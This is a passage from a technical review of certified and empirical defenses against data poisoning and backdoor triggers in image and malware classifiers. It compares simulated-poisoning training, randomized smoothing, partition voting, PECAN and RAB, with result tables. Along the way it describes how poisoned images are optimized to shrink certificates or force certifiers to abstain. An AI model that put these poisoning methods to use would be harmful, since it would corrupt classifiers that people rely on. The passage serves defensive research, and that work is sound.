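This is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. A training step on the apparently harmless poisons then has much the same effect as a step that teaches the network the wrong label directly. The defense also includes the targets in the batch with their correct labels, so the network learns to classify them correctly despite the poisons.

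Geiping and colleagues tested six attacks on single images and one backdoor attack, all on CIFAR-10. In some tests the developer trained a whole network from scratch, and in others retrained an existing network or just its last layer. The last two columns show how often the attack succeeded when the defense simulated the same attack, and when it simulated gradient matching instead.

| Attack | What the developer trains | No defense | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
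|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Whole network from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an existing network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Gradient matching (variant) | Last layer | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

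The single-image results come from at most 20 trials each, so a difference of five or ten percentage points may be only one or two trials, but the large drops are still convincing. Where possible, Geiping and colleagues also let the attacker adapt by computing the poisons on a model trained with the same defense, which is a stronger test than using poisons meant for an ordinary network.

The hidden-trigger backdoor is the only attack in the table with a trigger. As in Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack, the training images contain only small perturbations and the patch appears only at inference time. Gradient matching worked well as the simulated attack here too, even though it was designed for single images.

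### The cost in accuracy

Simulated poisoning gives clearly higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. Geiping and colleagues compared the two on the Bullseye Polytope attack, with 1% of the images poisoned and only the last layer retrained on them.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 minutes |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 minutes |
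| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% | 43 minutes |
| Simulated poisoning, 75% poisons | 10% | 88.64% | 40 minutes |

The two methods protected about equally well, since attack success rates of 5% and 10% are only one and two successes in 20 trials. Simulated poisoning reduced accuracy by 3.3 points, while adversarial training at 8/255 reduced it by 14.2. But simulated poisoning was much less effective when the share of simulated poisons was 50% instead of 75%, and the attack then succeeded 70% of the time.

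Two methods that search the training data for unusual images did even better on this attack, reducing its success rate to zero while keeping clean accuracy above 91%. Geiping and colleagues note that the setting suits such methods because many poisoned images cluster around one target. Their own defense also becomes slow when the developer trains the whole network from scratch. With gradient matching, training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

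### What the defender has to guess

The defender needs no trusted clean images and no knowledge of the trigger or the target photograph, but must choose what kind of attack to simulate and how large its changes may be. Geiping and colleagues assume that the simulated attacker knows the training procedure, so a real attacker with less information should do no better. This reasoning applies to attackers who use similar methods within the chosen size limit, but it gives little assurance against attackers who make a different kind of change.

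Experiments with visible patches show why the guess matters. Geiping and colleagues added a 4 × 4 patch to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the target class. The patch was either random noise or a Firefox logo. They then trained networks with several kinds of simulated patch.

| Simulated patch | Success of the noise trigger | Success of the logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
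| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Larger random noise | 33.9% | 54.5% |
| Computed by gradient matching | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Piece of another training image | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training on noise patches gave fair protection against a noise trigger and little against a logo. Patches computed to be as harmful as possible hardly helped, perhaps because five gradient steps are not enough to find a harmful one. The best option was CutMix, an existing method for improving accuracy that involves no adversarial computation. Here it copied a 16 × 16 piece of one training image into another and adjusted the label to reflect the mixture. It lowered clean accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

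The patch results are thus much weaker than those for small perturbations. Patch attacks succeeded less often after Gao and colleagues' spatial training, but accuracy fell more, though the two teams used different triggers and poisoning rates.

### Do the results hold on larger datasets?

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, as does much of the evidence on backdoor defenses generally. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defense.

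Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using each defense's default settings and up to five attacks. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which screens the data before training, worked well. It kept attack success rates to at most 0.7%, with an average clean accuracy of about 71%. The other defenses failed to stop the backdoors, reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, or did not finish.

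These experiments did not include any of the three redesigned forms of adversarial training, but they did include a method related to Zhao and Wressnegger's filter. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) starts from the same observation, that images are harder to turn into adversarial examples when they contain the trigger. The method isolates these images, then uses labels obtained from adversarial examples to break the link between the trigger and the target class. When Abad and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100, backdoor success was close to zero at low poisoning rates, but clean accuracy was only about 3%, which makes the network useless. Clean accuracy was just as low when they had not poisoned the data.

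This result shows that a principle that works on one dataset can depend heavily on settings chosen for that dataset. It doesn't show that Zhao and Wressnegger's method would fail in the same way, because the two methods treat the isolated images differently, and their networks stayed accurate on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes than CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues also acknowledge that default settings probably made several defenses look worse than they are.

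Gao and colleagues' combined method worked fairly well on CIFAR-100, but less well than on CIFAR-10. Attacks succeeded 5.46% of the time on average, and the random blend attack succeeded 22.88% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, a loss of almost 20 points compared with 13 on CIFAR-10. If the loss keeps growing with the number of classes, the method may reduce accuracy too much to be useful on ImageNet, even if it stops the backdoor.

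The main pattern for per-pixel training has better support because two teams found it independently. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training at 8/255 reduced the success of every whole-image trigger to below 14%, but fixed patches with false labels still succeeded at least 99% of the time on all three datasets. The exact percentages are less certain because neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhao and Wressnegger report how much their results vary between runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defense, the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses.

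## A robustness certificate for a poisoned classifier

A defense that has stopped every attack so far may still fail against the next one. A certificate proves, for one image, that no perturbation smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, can change the classifier's answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect such a proof to cover small backdoor triggers too. Schneider and colleagues disagree. They list randomized smoothing, a method of producing certificates for large networks, among the defenses that don't work against backdoors.

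### Certifying by majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a radius the majority vote in randomized smoothing supports. Their procedure is:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every color value. Classify the copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
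2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the share of votes that the candidate would get from an unlimited number of copies. The chance that the bound is too high is at most 0.1%.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $R$. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

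where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p = 0.99$ it is about 2.33. With a noise level of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, the radius is therefore

$$0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$$

measured as an L2 length. The candidate would need about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to support a bound of 0.99.

The proof works because a perturbation $\delta$ shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. The noise spreads them so widely that the shifted copies largely overlap with the original ones, which limits how much the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier for which it changes most, one with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Even for this classifier, the candidate keeps a share of at least

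$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the candidate's share from 99% to about 91%, and one of length 1.0 to about 63%. At length 1.16 the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

The proof uses only the classifier's votes, so it holds for any network design, whether the training data is clean or poisoned.

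### How large can the radius be?

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because a finite sample never proves that the true share is 100%. If all $n$ copies get the same label and the permitted chance of error is $\alpha$, the radius is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

With 100,000 noisy copies of the input and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8 times the noise level, or 1.9 for a noise level of 0.5.

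Schneider and colleagues' ImageNet patch has an L2 length of about 38 on a gray background. To certify an image against it, the developer would need a noise level of about 10, when the whole range from black to white is only 1. Using more copies to make up for less noise is impractical, since even a noise level of 1 would require a number of copies with over 300 digits. A better formula for the radius wouldn't help either, because Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius is valid for every classifier with the same vote shares.

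The noise also makes images harder to recognize, so large radii cost accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without the radius requirement | Noise level |
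|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

A perturbation of length 1.0 is small for an image with 150,528 color values. It can, for example, change 1,000 of them by about 8 steps out of 255. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, while a vote among 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

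More recent methods clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and then pass the cleaned copy to an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model doesn't always estimate the noise correctly, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most harmful of these errors. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8%, the best earlier result in the comparison, to 92.0%. Handwritten digits are much easier to recognize through noise than photographs, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on ImageNet.

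Researchers have also tried to avoid choosing one noise level for all images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the level between images and reports strong results at both small and large radii, with levels of up to 1.0. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested levels of up to 2.0 on ImageNet. Even at 2.0, with 100,000 copies, the radius could not exceed about 7.6, a fifth of the length of the universal patch.

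### What a certificate on a clean image guarantees

Suppose a developer certifies a clean photograph of a stop sign with a radius of 1.16. The developer doesn't know that the network has a backdoor whose trigger would change this photograph by a length of 0.9. The proof covers every image within 1.16 of the photograph, including the one with the trigger, so the majority vote must still be "stop sign".

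It follows that if a backdoor does work on an image, the certificate on the clean version must be smaller than the trigger. A developer can use this to limit the success of triggers that nobody has discovered yet. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted an ImageNet backdoor with a trigger of one pixel. On a gray background, a black or white pixel has an L2 length of

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.87$$

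If a smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0, a trigger within that radius can cause errors on at most 63% of the test images. The 37% in the table comes from a network trained on clean data. A poisoned network might score lower, but the developer can measure its certified accuracy on clean images without knowing what the trigger looks like.

The guarantee applies only to the majority vote. If the developer certifies the smoothed classifier but runs the underlying network once per image to save time, the trigger may work as before.

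Schneider and colleagues' general claim is therefore wrong for small triggers, although the certificate gives no protection against the triggers they used. The 3 × 3 sticker on a CIFAR-10 image is a borderline case, with an L2 length of about 2.6. Covering it at a noise level of 1.0 would take about 99.5% of the votes, and Cohen and colleagues note that small images become unrecognizable at lower noise levels than large ones.

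The noise is also unlikely to hide a large trigger from the network. At a noise level of 0.5, the sticker shifts the noisy copies by 5.2 standard deviations, and the ImageNet patch shifts them by 76. Developers normally train the network on noisy images, so it can learn to recognize the trigger through the noise. The network could then assign nearly all the copies to the attacker's class.

### What a certificate on a triggered image means

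A classifier in use may receive images that already contain a trigger, and it can certify these too. Suppose the sticker changes a clean image by 2.6, and the noise level is 0.5. If 99% of the votes on the clean image are for the correct class, and 99% of the votes on the triggered image are for the target class, each image gets a certificate with a radius of 1.16. The two certified regions don't overlap, because

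$$1.16 + 1.16 < 2.6$$

Both certificates are valid, and one of them certifies the attacker's answer.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change, but doesn't show that the class is correct or that nobody has altered the image. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives 75% of the vote to the same class. It can certify every image, though most of its answers will be wrong.

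Attacked images may tend to have smaller certificates, because an attacker looking for a small perturbation usually stops just past the boundary between two classes. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical support. It is probably even less reliable for backdoors, because a poisoner can choose a conspicuous trigger that moves the image far past the boundary.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because knowing where adversarial examples cannot exist helps an attacker search for them. However, poisoners can also interfere with certificates, by shrinking their radius or making certification fail.

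### Poisoning that shrinks the radius

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed poisoned images that shrink a classifier's certificates for one class. The attacker makes faint changes to training images of that class, keeps their correct labels, and uses no trigger.

The attacker has to solve two optimization problems, one inside the other. Let $u$ be the poisoned images and $\bar R$ the average certified radius on clean images of the chosen class, counting misclassified images as zero. The attacker looks for

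$$\min_{u}\; \bar R\big(\theta^*(u)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(u) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{robust}}\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup u;\, \theta\big)$$

In the inner problem, the victim trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the poisoned images, given how that training will turn out. Mehra and colleagues solved both problems approximately. They trained a network for a while on the current poisoned images, then estimated how a small change to these images would alter the trained weights and thus the radius. They used this estimate to adjust the images, then repeated the process. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so they used average class probabilities instead.

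Their analysis of a simple linear classifier explains why this can work. With one input value and two classes, training puts the boundary halfway between the class averages. If the attacker moves one class's training examples away from the other class by $\epsilon$, the boundary moves in the same direction by $\epsilon/2$. The clean test examples of the shifted class stay where they were, so the boundary is closer to them and their certificates shrink.

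The team tested three ways of training a network for smoothing:

- Gaussian augmentation trains it on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did.
- MACER also changes the loss to reward a larger certified radius.
- SmoothAdv uses adversarial training, with perturbations computed against the smoothed classifier.

The table gives the results for ships in CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. No color value in the poisoned images changed by more than 0.03, or about 8/255. The last column is the share of ships that the classifier labeled correctly with a certificate of any size.

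| Training | Noise level | Average radius, clean → poisoned | Loss of radius | Certified ships, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 0.521 → 0.059 | 89% | 85.8% → 26.8% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.50 | 0.634 → 0.221 | 65% | 75.0% → 42.3% |
| MACER | 0.25 | 0.593 → 0.379 | 36% | 83.8% → 72.4% |
| MACER | 0.50 | 0.759 → 0.521 | 31% | 72.9% → 65.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.504 → 0.271 | 46% | 78.8% → 55.8% |
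| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.479 → 0.277 | 42% | 65.8% → 49.1% |

The paper's summary reports a loss of more than 30%, which is true of every CIFAR-10 result. On MNIST, the loss was only about a quarter with SmoothAdv, but around half or more with Gaussian augmentation.

The poisoned classifiers' smaller certificates reflected a real loss of robustness. With Gaussian augmentation at noise level 0.25, the average length of the PGD perturbation needed to change a ship's label fell from 1.75 to 0.13 after poisoning. Poisoned images computed for one training method also reduced the certified radius under the other two, and they worked on larger networks than the one the attacker had used.

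An attacker who doesn't plan for robust training does much worse than one who does. Mehra and colleagues computed poisoned images meant to ruin the accuracy of an ordinary network. The images cut accuracy on ships from 92.7% to 0.4% under ordinary training, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% under the Gaussian augmentation used to train for certificates. The team didn't test ImageNet because the two-level optimization would take too much computation.

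### Triggers that make certification fail

A system that relies on certificates needs a fallback for inputs it cannot certify. A self-driving car, for example, might ask its driver to take over. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted a backdoor that lets an attacker trigger the fallback. The attacker puts a white 4 × 4 patch on some images, labels them at random and adds them to the training data. The network can't learn a consistent answer for images with the patch, so its scores for different classes end up close together. Certification then tends to fail, because it needs a clear gap between the scores.

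Lorenz and colleagues used a certifier based on linear bounds rather than randomized smoothing. It tracks the range of possible scores through the network, as interval bound propagation does, but the linear functions make the ranges tighter. It either certifies an image for a fixed L-infinity budget or abstains.

They added poisoned images equal to 1% of the MNIST training set. Each cell below gives the percentage of triggered images that the certifier could certify, first for a network trained on clean data and then for a poisoned one.

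| Training | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.04 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 → 15.6 | 58.3 → 1.4 | 20.6 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 92.3 → 15.7 | 70.6 → 2.6 | 33.8 → 0.0 | 10.3 → 0.0 |
| Training for certificates | 97.2 → 33.8 | 96.5 → 45.9 | 95.7 → 84.7 | 94.8 → 93.6 |

At the two larger budgets, 100% of triggered images went to the fallback after ordinary or adversarial training, but between 66% and 96% of them would have gone there without any poisoning. The effect of poisoning is clearer in the adversarially trained network at budget 0.03, where it raised the fallback rate from 29.4% to 97.4%.

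The paper's summary mentions a loss of up to 95 percentage points with 1% poisoned data, but in the detailed results that figure comes from a stronger attack in which the attacker controls the whole training process. With poisoning alone, the largest loss in the table is 77 points. In a separate MNIST test with ordinary training and a budget of 0.02, 1% poisoning lowered the certified share of triggered images from 88.3% to 3.5%, a loss of about 85 points.

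On images without the trigger, the poisoned networks were about as accurate as clean ones, and the share of certified images fell by at most six percentage points. A developer who tested certification only on clean images would have little reason to suspect poisoning. Those certificates were correct for the clean images, but they did not cover the trigger patch, because it can change a pixel by 1.0, at least twenty times the budget.

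For networks trained for certificates, the certifier still certified 93.6% of triggered images at budget 0.05. Many of the certificates must have been for wrong answers, because these networks' accuracy on triggered images averaged only 8.8% over the budgets tested, about what random guessing would achieve on ten digits. Lorenz and colleagues think this kind of training emphasizes large gaps between scores so strongly that the network settles on an arbitrary label for triggered images.

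The attack also worked on German traffic signs, where the share of certified triggered images fell from 83.0% to 40.8% with training for certificates and a budget of 0.005. Existing backdoor defenses didn't help much. Neural Cleanse looks for a target class that images can reach unusually easily, but this backdoor has none. On one MNIST network, pruning three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean images. Lorenz and colleagues expect that similar backdoors could affect randomized smoothing but did not test this.

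### Certificates against patches

A sticker can change an image by a large L2 distance while covering only a small area. Some certificates therefore assume that an attacker can change only a limited area, but can change it in any way. If these certificates hold regardless of how the network was trained, they should cover sticker triggers that an L2 certificate cannot.

One such method, PatchCleanser, moves a black mask across the image and classifies each masked version. If the predicted labels differ, it adds a second mask and classifies the image again with each pair of positions. For any sticker that fits under the mask, at least one position hides it completely. If a clean image keeps its correct label under every pair of masks, no sticker of that size can change the final label. This holds whether or not the network has a backdoor.

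However, the attacker could use a black square like the mask as the trigger. The masks would then activate the backdoor on clean images, and few of those images would get a certificate for the correct class. Accuracy would also fall sharply, so the developer would probably notice.

PatchGuard, another patch defense, uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A sticker can then corrupt only a few features, and the method masks the most suspicious ones. *BadEncoder* (2021) tested it on backdoored classifiers. The attacker had modified an encoder rather than poisoning training data. An encoder is a pretrained network that turns images into features for other people's classifiers. The table gives the results for classifiers of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects.

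| Dataset | Certified accuracy | Backdoor success with PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0% | 56.34% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0% | 59.89% |
| STL10 (objects) | 0% | 46.46% |

PatchGuard made the trigger less successful but certified no images. The researchers suspect that its guarantee is too cautious, because it has to allow for a different worst-case patch on every image, while a backdoor uses the same patch on all of them. This may explain the missing certificates, but the trigger still worked about half the time. That result doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only certified images.

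*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024) reports a similar failure on a medical image classifier. With PatchGuard set for patches of size 32, certified accuracy was 8.5% and accuracy on clean images was only 36.9%.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies patterns that act like triggers on networks nobody has poisoned. PatchCleanser did no better on this problem, certifying close to 0% of the images with these patterns. Many of the patterns were too large or too spread out to fit under a mask.

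None of these experiments tested a small sticker trigger, planted by poisoning, on a network whose predictions are certified against patches for many clean images. The proof should hold in that case, and the practical difficulty is training such a network to be accurate enough.

A developer who doesn't need a proof can try to remove triggers of any shape. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents a method that finds the regions responsible for a suspicious classification and repaints them with a diffusion model. It needs no access to the classifier's weights or to clean images, and it handles patches, faintly blended triggers, and multiple triggers. In the best case it reduced the attack success rate to 1.16%, but an attacker who knows the method may find a trigger that survives the repainting.

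## Certificates that cover the training data

The certificates described so far cover triggers on the test image but not poisoning of the training data. A full guarantee against backdoors has to cover both. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, state it as

$$A_{\tilde D}(\tilde x) = A_D(x) \quad\text{for all } \tilde D \in S_r(D) \text{ and } \tilde x \in \pi(x)$$

$A_D(x)$ is the class that a model trained on data $D$ gives to image $x$. $S_r(D)$ contains every dataset that an attacker can produce from $D$ with at most $r$ insertions or deletions, and $\pi(x)$ contains every version of the image with a trigger inside some size limit. For the certificate to hold, a poisoned model must give the triggered image the same class that a clean model would have given the clean image. That class can still be wrong, because clean models also make mistakes.

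A developer can compute a certificate from the poisoned data and the image containing the trigger, and it will also hold for the clean versions, which the developer never sees. If the attacker needed $r$ changes to get from the clean data to the poisoned data, $r$ changes also lead back. Likewise, removing the trigger from the image takes as many changes as adding it did.

### Fifty models and a vote

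Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a simple way to cover the training data. Their method, partition voting, works as follows:

1. Compute a number from each training image, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the image to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train a separate network on each part, with fixed random settings so that the same part always produces the same network.
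3. Let all $k$ networks classify the test image, and return the class with the most votes.

Which part an image goes into depends only on the image itself, so an image that an attacker inserts affects one part and can change only one vote. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its new pixel values may move it to a different part.

Suppose that a developer splits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images among 50 networks, 1,000 each. For a photograph of a ship, 30 networks vote "ship", 11 vote "truck" and 9 vote for other classes. Each poisoned network can at worst switch from ship to truck, which reduces the lead by two. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the vote withstands

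$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{30 - 11}{2} \right\rfloor = 9$$

changes. After nine switches, ship still leads by 21 to 20, but a tenth would put truck ahead. (If the tie-breaking rule favors the runner-up, the developer subtracts one from the lead first.) The answer is therefore safe against nine inserted images or four altered ones, whatever they contain and however the attacker labels them.

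The table shows how many changes the method tolerated while still classifying half of the test images correctly. The training times assume that one graphics processor trains the networks one after another.

| Dataset | Networks | Changes tolerated | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 1.2 hours |
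| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 2.4 hours |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 2.7 hours |

A certificate can never cover more changes than half the number of networks, so a large certificate needs many networks, which leaves each one fewer images to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 networks to 250 made the individual networks so much worse that the typical certificate shrank. Nine changes are also few compared with real attacks. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 altered images, which count as 150 changes, to plant a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10.

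For an attacker who can alter only labels, Levine and Feizi report much larger certificates, up to 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10. This version of the defense lets every network learn from all the images without their labels, so it assumes that the images are clean. A backdoor attacker breaks that assumption by putting triggers in the images.

Partition voting may leave little room for improvement. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained somewhat larger certificates by using each image to train several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), by the same researchers, conjectures a limit on how much poisoning any defense can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partition voting is within a constant factor of that limit, provided its networks learn from as few examples as possible.

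### What a trigger does to the vote

Poisoning can affect only some of the 50 networks, but all of them see the trigger. The nine-change certificate compares clean and poisoned training on the same image, so it doesn't apply when the attacker also changes the image. One can split the desired guarantee into two steps:

$$A_{\tilde D}(\tilde x) = A_D(\tilde x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_D(\tilde x) = A_D(x)$$

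Partition voting can prove the first step if the developer counts the votes on the triggered image. It doesn't prove the second step, that the trigger doesn't fool a cleanly trained ensemble. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting protects against backdoors if we assume the trigger fails without poisoning.

The assumption is reasonable for a yellow square on a stop sign. It fails for a trigger that is also an adversarial perturbation, such as the patterns that Lin and colleagues computed on a surrogate. In a malware detection example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker altered 0.1% of the training files and used a trigger that changes three of a file's 2,351 features, chosen because they matter most to the classifier. A vote among 3,000 networks gave a certified wrong answer on 1.97% of malware without the trigger and 24.87%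 with it. These certificates allowed for all the poisoned files, so the trigger would have caused the same mistakes in an ensemble trained on clean data.

### A certificate for every voter

PECAN, the method by Zhang and colleagues, proves both steps. After splitting the data and training the networks, it asks of each one whether any trigger within the size limit could change its answer on this image. It uses an existing certifier based on bounds, which either proves that no such trigger exists or abstains. PECAN then assumes the worst about every network for which the certifier abstained:

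$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3}{2} \right\rfloor$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the certified votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $N_3$ is the number of abstentions. If the result is negative, PECAN gives no certificate.

In the ship example, suppose that the certifier succeeds on 26 of the 30 votes for ship, 5 of the 11 for truck and 7 of the other 9. It abstains on the remaining 12. The tolerated number of changes falls from nine to

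$$\left\lfloor \frac{26 - 5 - 12}{2} \right\rfloor = 4$$

In the worst case, the trigger makes all 12 uncertified networks vote truck and the poisoning switches four certified ones to truck, but ship still wins 22 to 21. The guarantee now covers four insertions, or two altered images, combined with any trigger within the limit.

The triggers in the image experiments were very small. In one test the trigger could change a single feature of the input, such as a pixel, and in another, every color value by up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.1 on MNIST. With 50 networks on CIFAR-10, the formula gives at most 25 changes, which is 12 altered images or 0.024% of the data. On MNIST, PECAN had no certified accuracy once the attacker could alter about 1% of the images, even with 3,000 networks.

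Training was fairly quick, at 0.6 hours for the CIFAR-10 networks and 10.5 hours for 3,000 MNIST networks, and each certificate took seconds. But the single-feature tests used simple four-layer networks, because the certifier abstains more often on deeper ones. A stronger certifier took 42 minutes to check one Tiny-ImageNet image on 100 larger networks. Zhang and colleagues say the method can't yet handle datasets as large as ImageNet.

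### The malware test

Zhang and colleagues also compared PECAN with its two components on the malware attack. The first column gives the share of triggered malware that the defense wrongly classified as harmless with a certificate or, where there was no defense, the share that the model misclassified.

| Defense | Wrong answer | Correct answer | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.37% | 33.63% | – |
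| Partition voting only | 24.87% | 19.59% | 55.54% |
| Inference-time certificate only | 6.58% | 29.05% | 64.38% |
| PECAN | 1.18% | 21.39% | 77.43% |

PECAN made by far the fewest certified mistakes, but gave no certificate for more than three quarters of the files. The attacker had altered 600 of the 600,000 training files, which count as 1,200 changes. To tolerate that many, the winning class needs a lead of 2,400 votes among 3,000 networks after subtracting the abstentions. PECAN also gave no certificate for 41% of harmless files, so a person or another system would have to check many of them. Without the inference-time certificates, its networks always gave an answer, and were wrong on 25.47% of triggered malware.

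The third row bears on the claim by Schneider and colleagues that such defenses are ineffective against backdoors. The inference-time certificate is designed to defend against adversarial perturbations, not poisoning. Zhang and colleagues count it as a failure because it still certified wrong answers on 6.58% of triggered malware. But it also did so on 5.76% of the same malware without the trigger, so the trigger added less than one percentage point, as the theory predicts. If the certifier approves a wrong answer on a triggered file, the proof also covers the clean file three features away, so the network must be wrong about that one too. Most of the remaining errors were thus ordinary mistakes by a poor classifier. The defense left many files without a certificate, but it did stop the trigger from fooling the network.

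### Adding noise to the training set

Randomized smoothing can cover the training data as well. *Cert-SSB* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, RAB, developed by Weber and colleagues. RAB treats the training set and the test image as one long input and adds Gaussian noise to all of it. The developer trains a network on the noisy training set and uses it to classify the noisy test image. Unlike ordinary smoothing, RAB repeats both training and classification many times, with fresh noise each time, and returns the most common answer.

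The same radius formula applies, but the radius now limits the attacker's total change:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2 + \|\tau\|_2^2} < R$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to training image $i$, and $\tau$ is the trigger on the test image. If the attacker adds the same trigger to $m$ training images, the left side becomes $\|\tau\|_2\sqrt{m+1}$, so each poisoned image uses up some of the radius.

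If a developer trains 1,000 networks at a noise level of 1.0 and all of them agree, the certified radius is about 2.46 at 99.9% confidence. A one-pixel trigger on a gray background has a length of 0.87, so the certificate covers at most seven poisoned images. It doesn't cover the 3 × 3 sticker even if the attacker poisons no training images, because the sticker's length of about 2.6 exceeds the radius.

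Levine and Feizi made a similar criticism of an early version of RAB. On a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest certificate it reported covered a change of only 2 pixels across the whole training set. They also pointed out that its certificates didn't allow for changed labels, so they didn't cover dirty-label attacks.

The amount of training is another problem, because each network needs its own noisy copy of the full training set. The resulting guarantee is statistical and has a small chance of error. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer can reuse the same networks for only a limited number of certificates before training new ones. PECAN and partition voting don't have this limit because their proofs involve no chance.

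RAB adds the same amount of noise to every image. Heavy noise easily causes images near the boundary between classes to be misclassified, while images farther away could tolerate more and get a larger certified radius. Cert-SSB, by Qiao and colleagues, therefore adjusts the noise level for each image by gradient steps that increase its certified radius, then trains several networks with these levels.

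When the noise varies between images, two nearby images might receive overlapping certified regions with different answers, and the two certificates cannot both be right. Cert-SSB stores the regions it has already certified and adjusts each new one to avoid conflicts. Qiao and colleagues report better certificates than with fixed noise on several benchmark datasets. But better noise levels probably don't change the underlying problem that the changes to all the poisoned images count toward the same radius.

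### Fewer poisoned images per network

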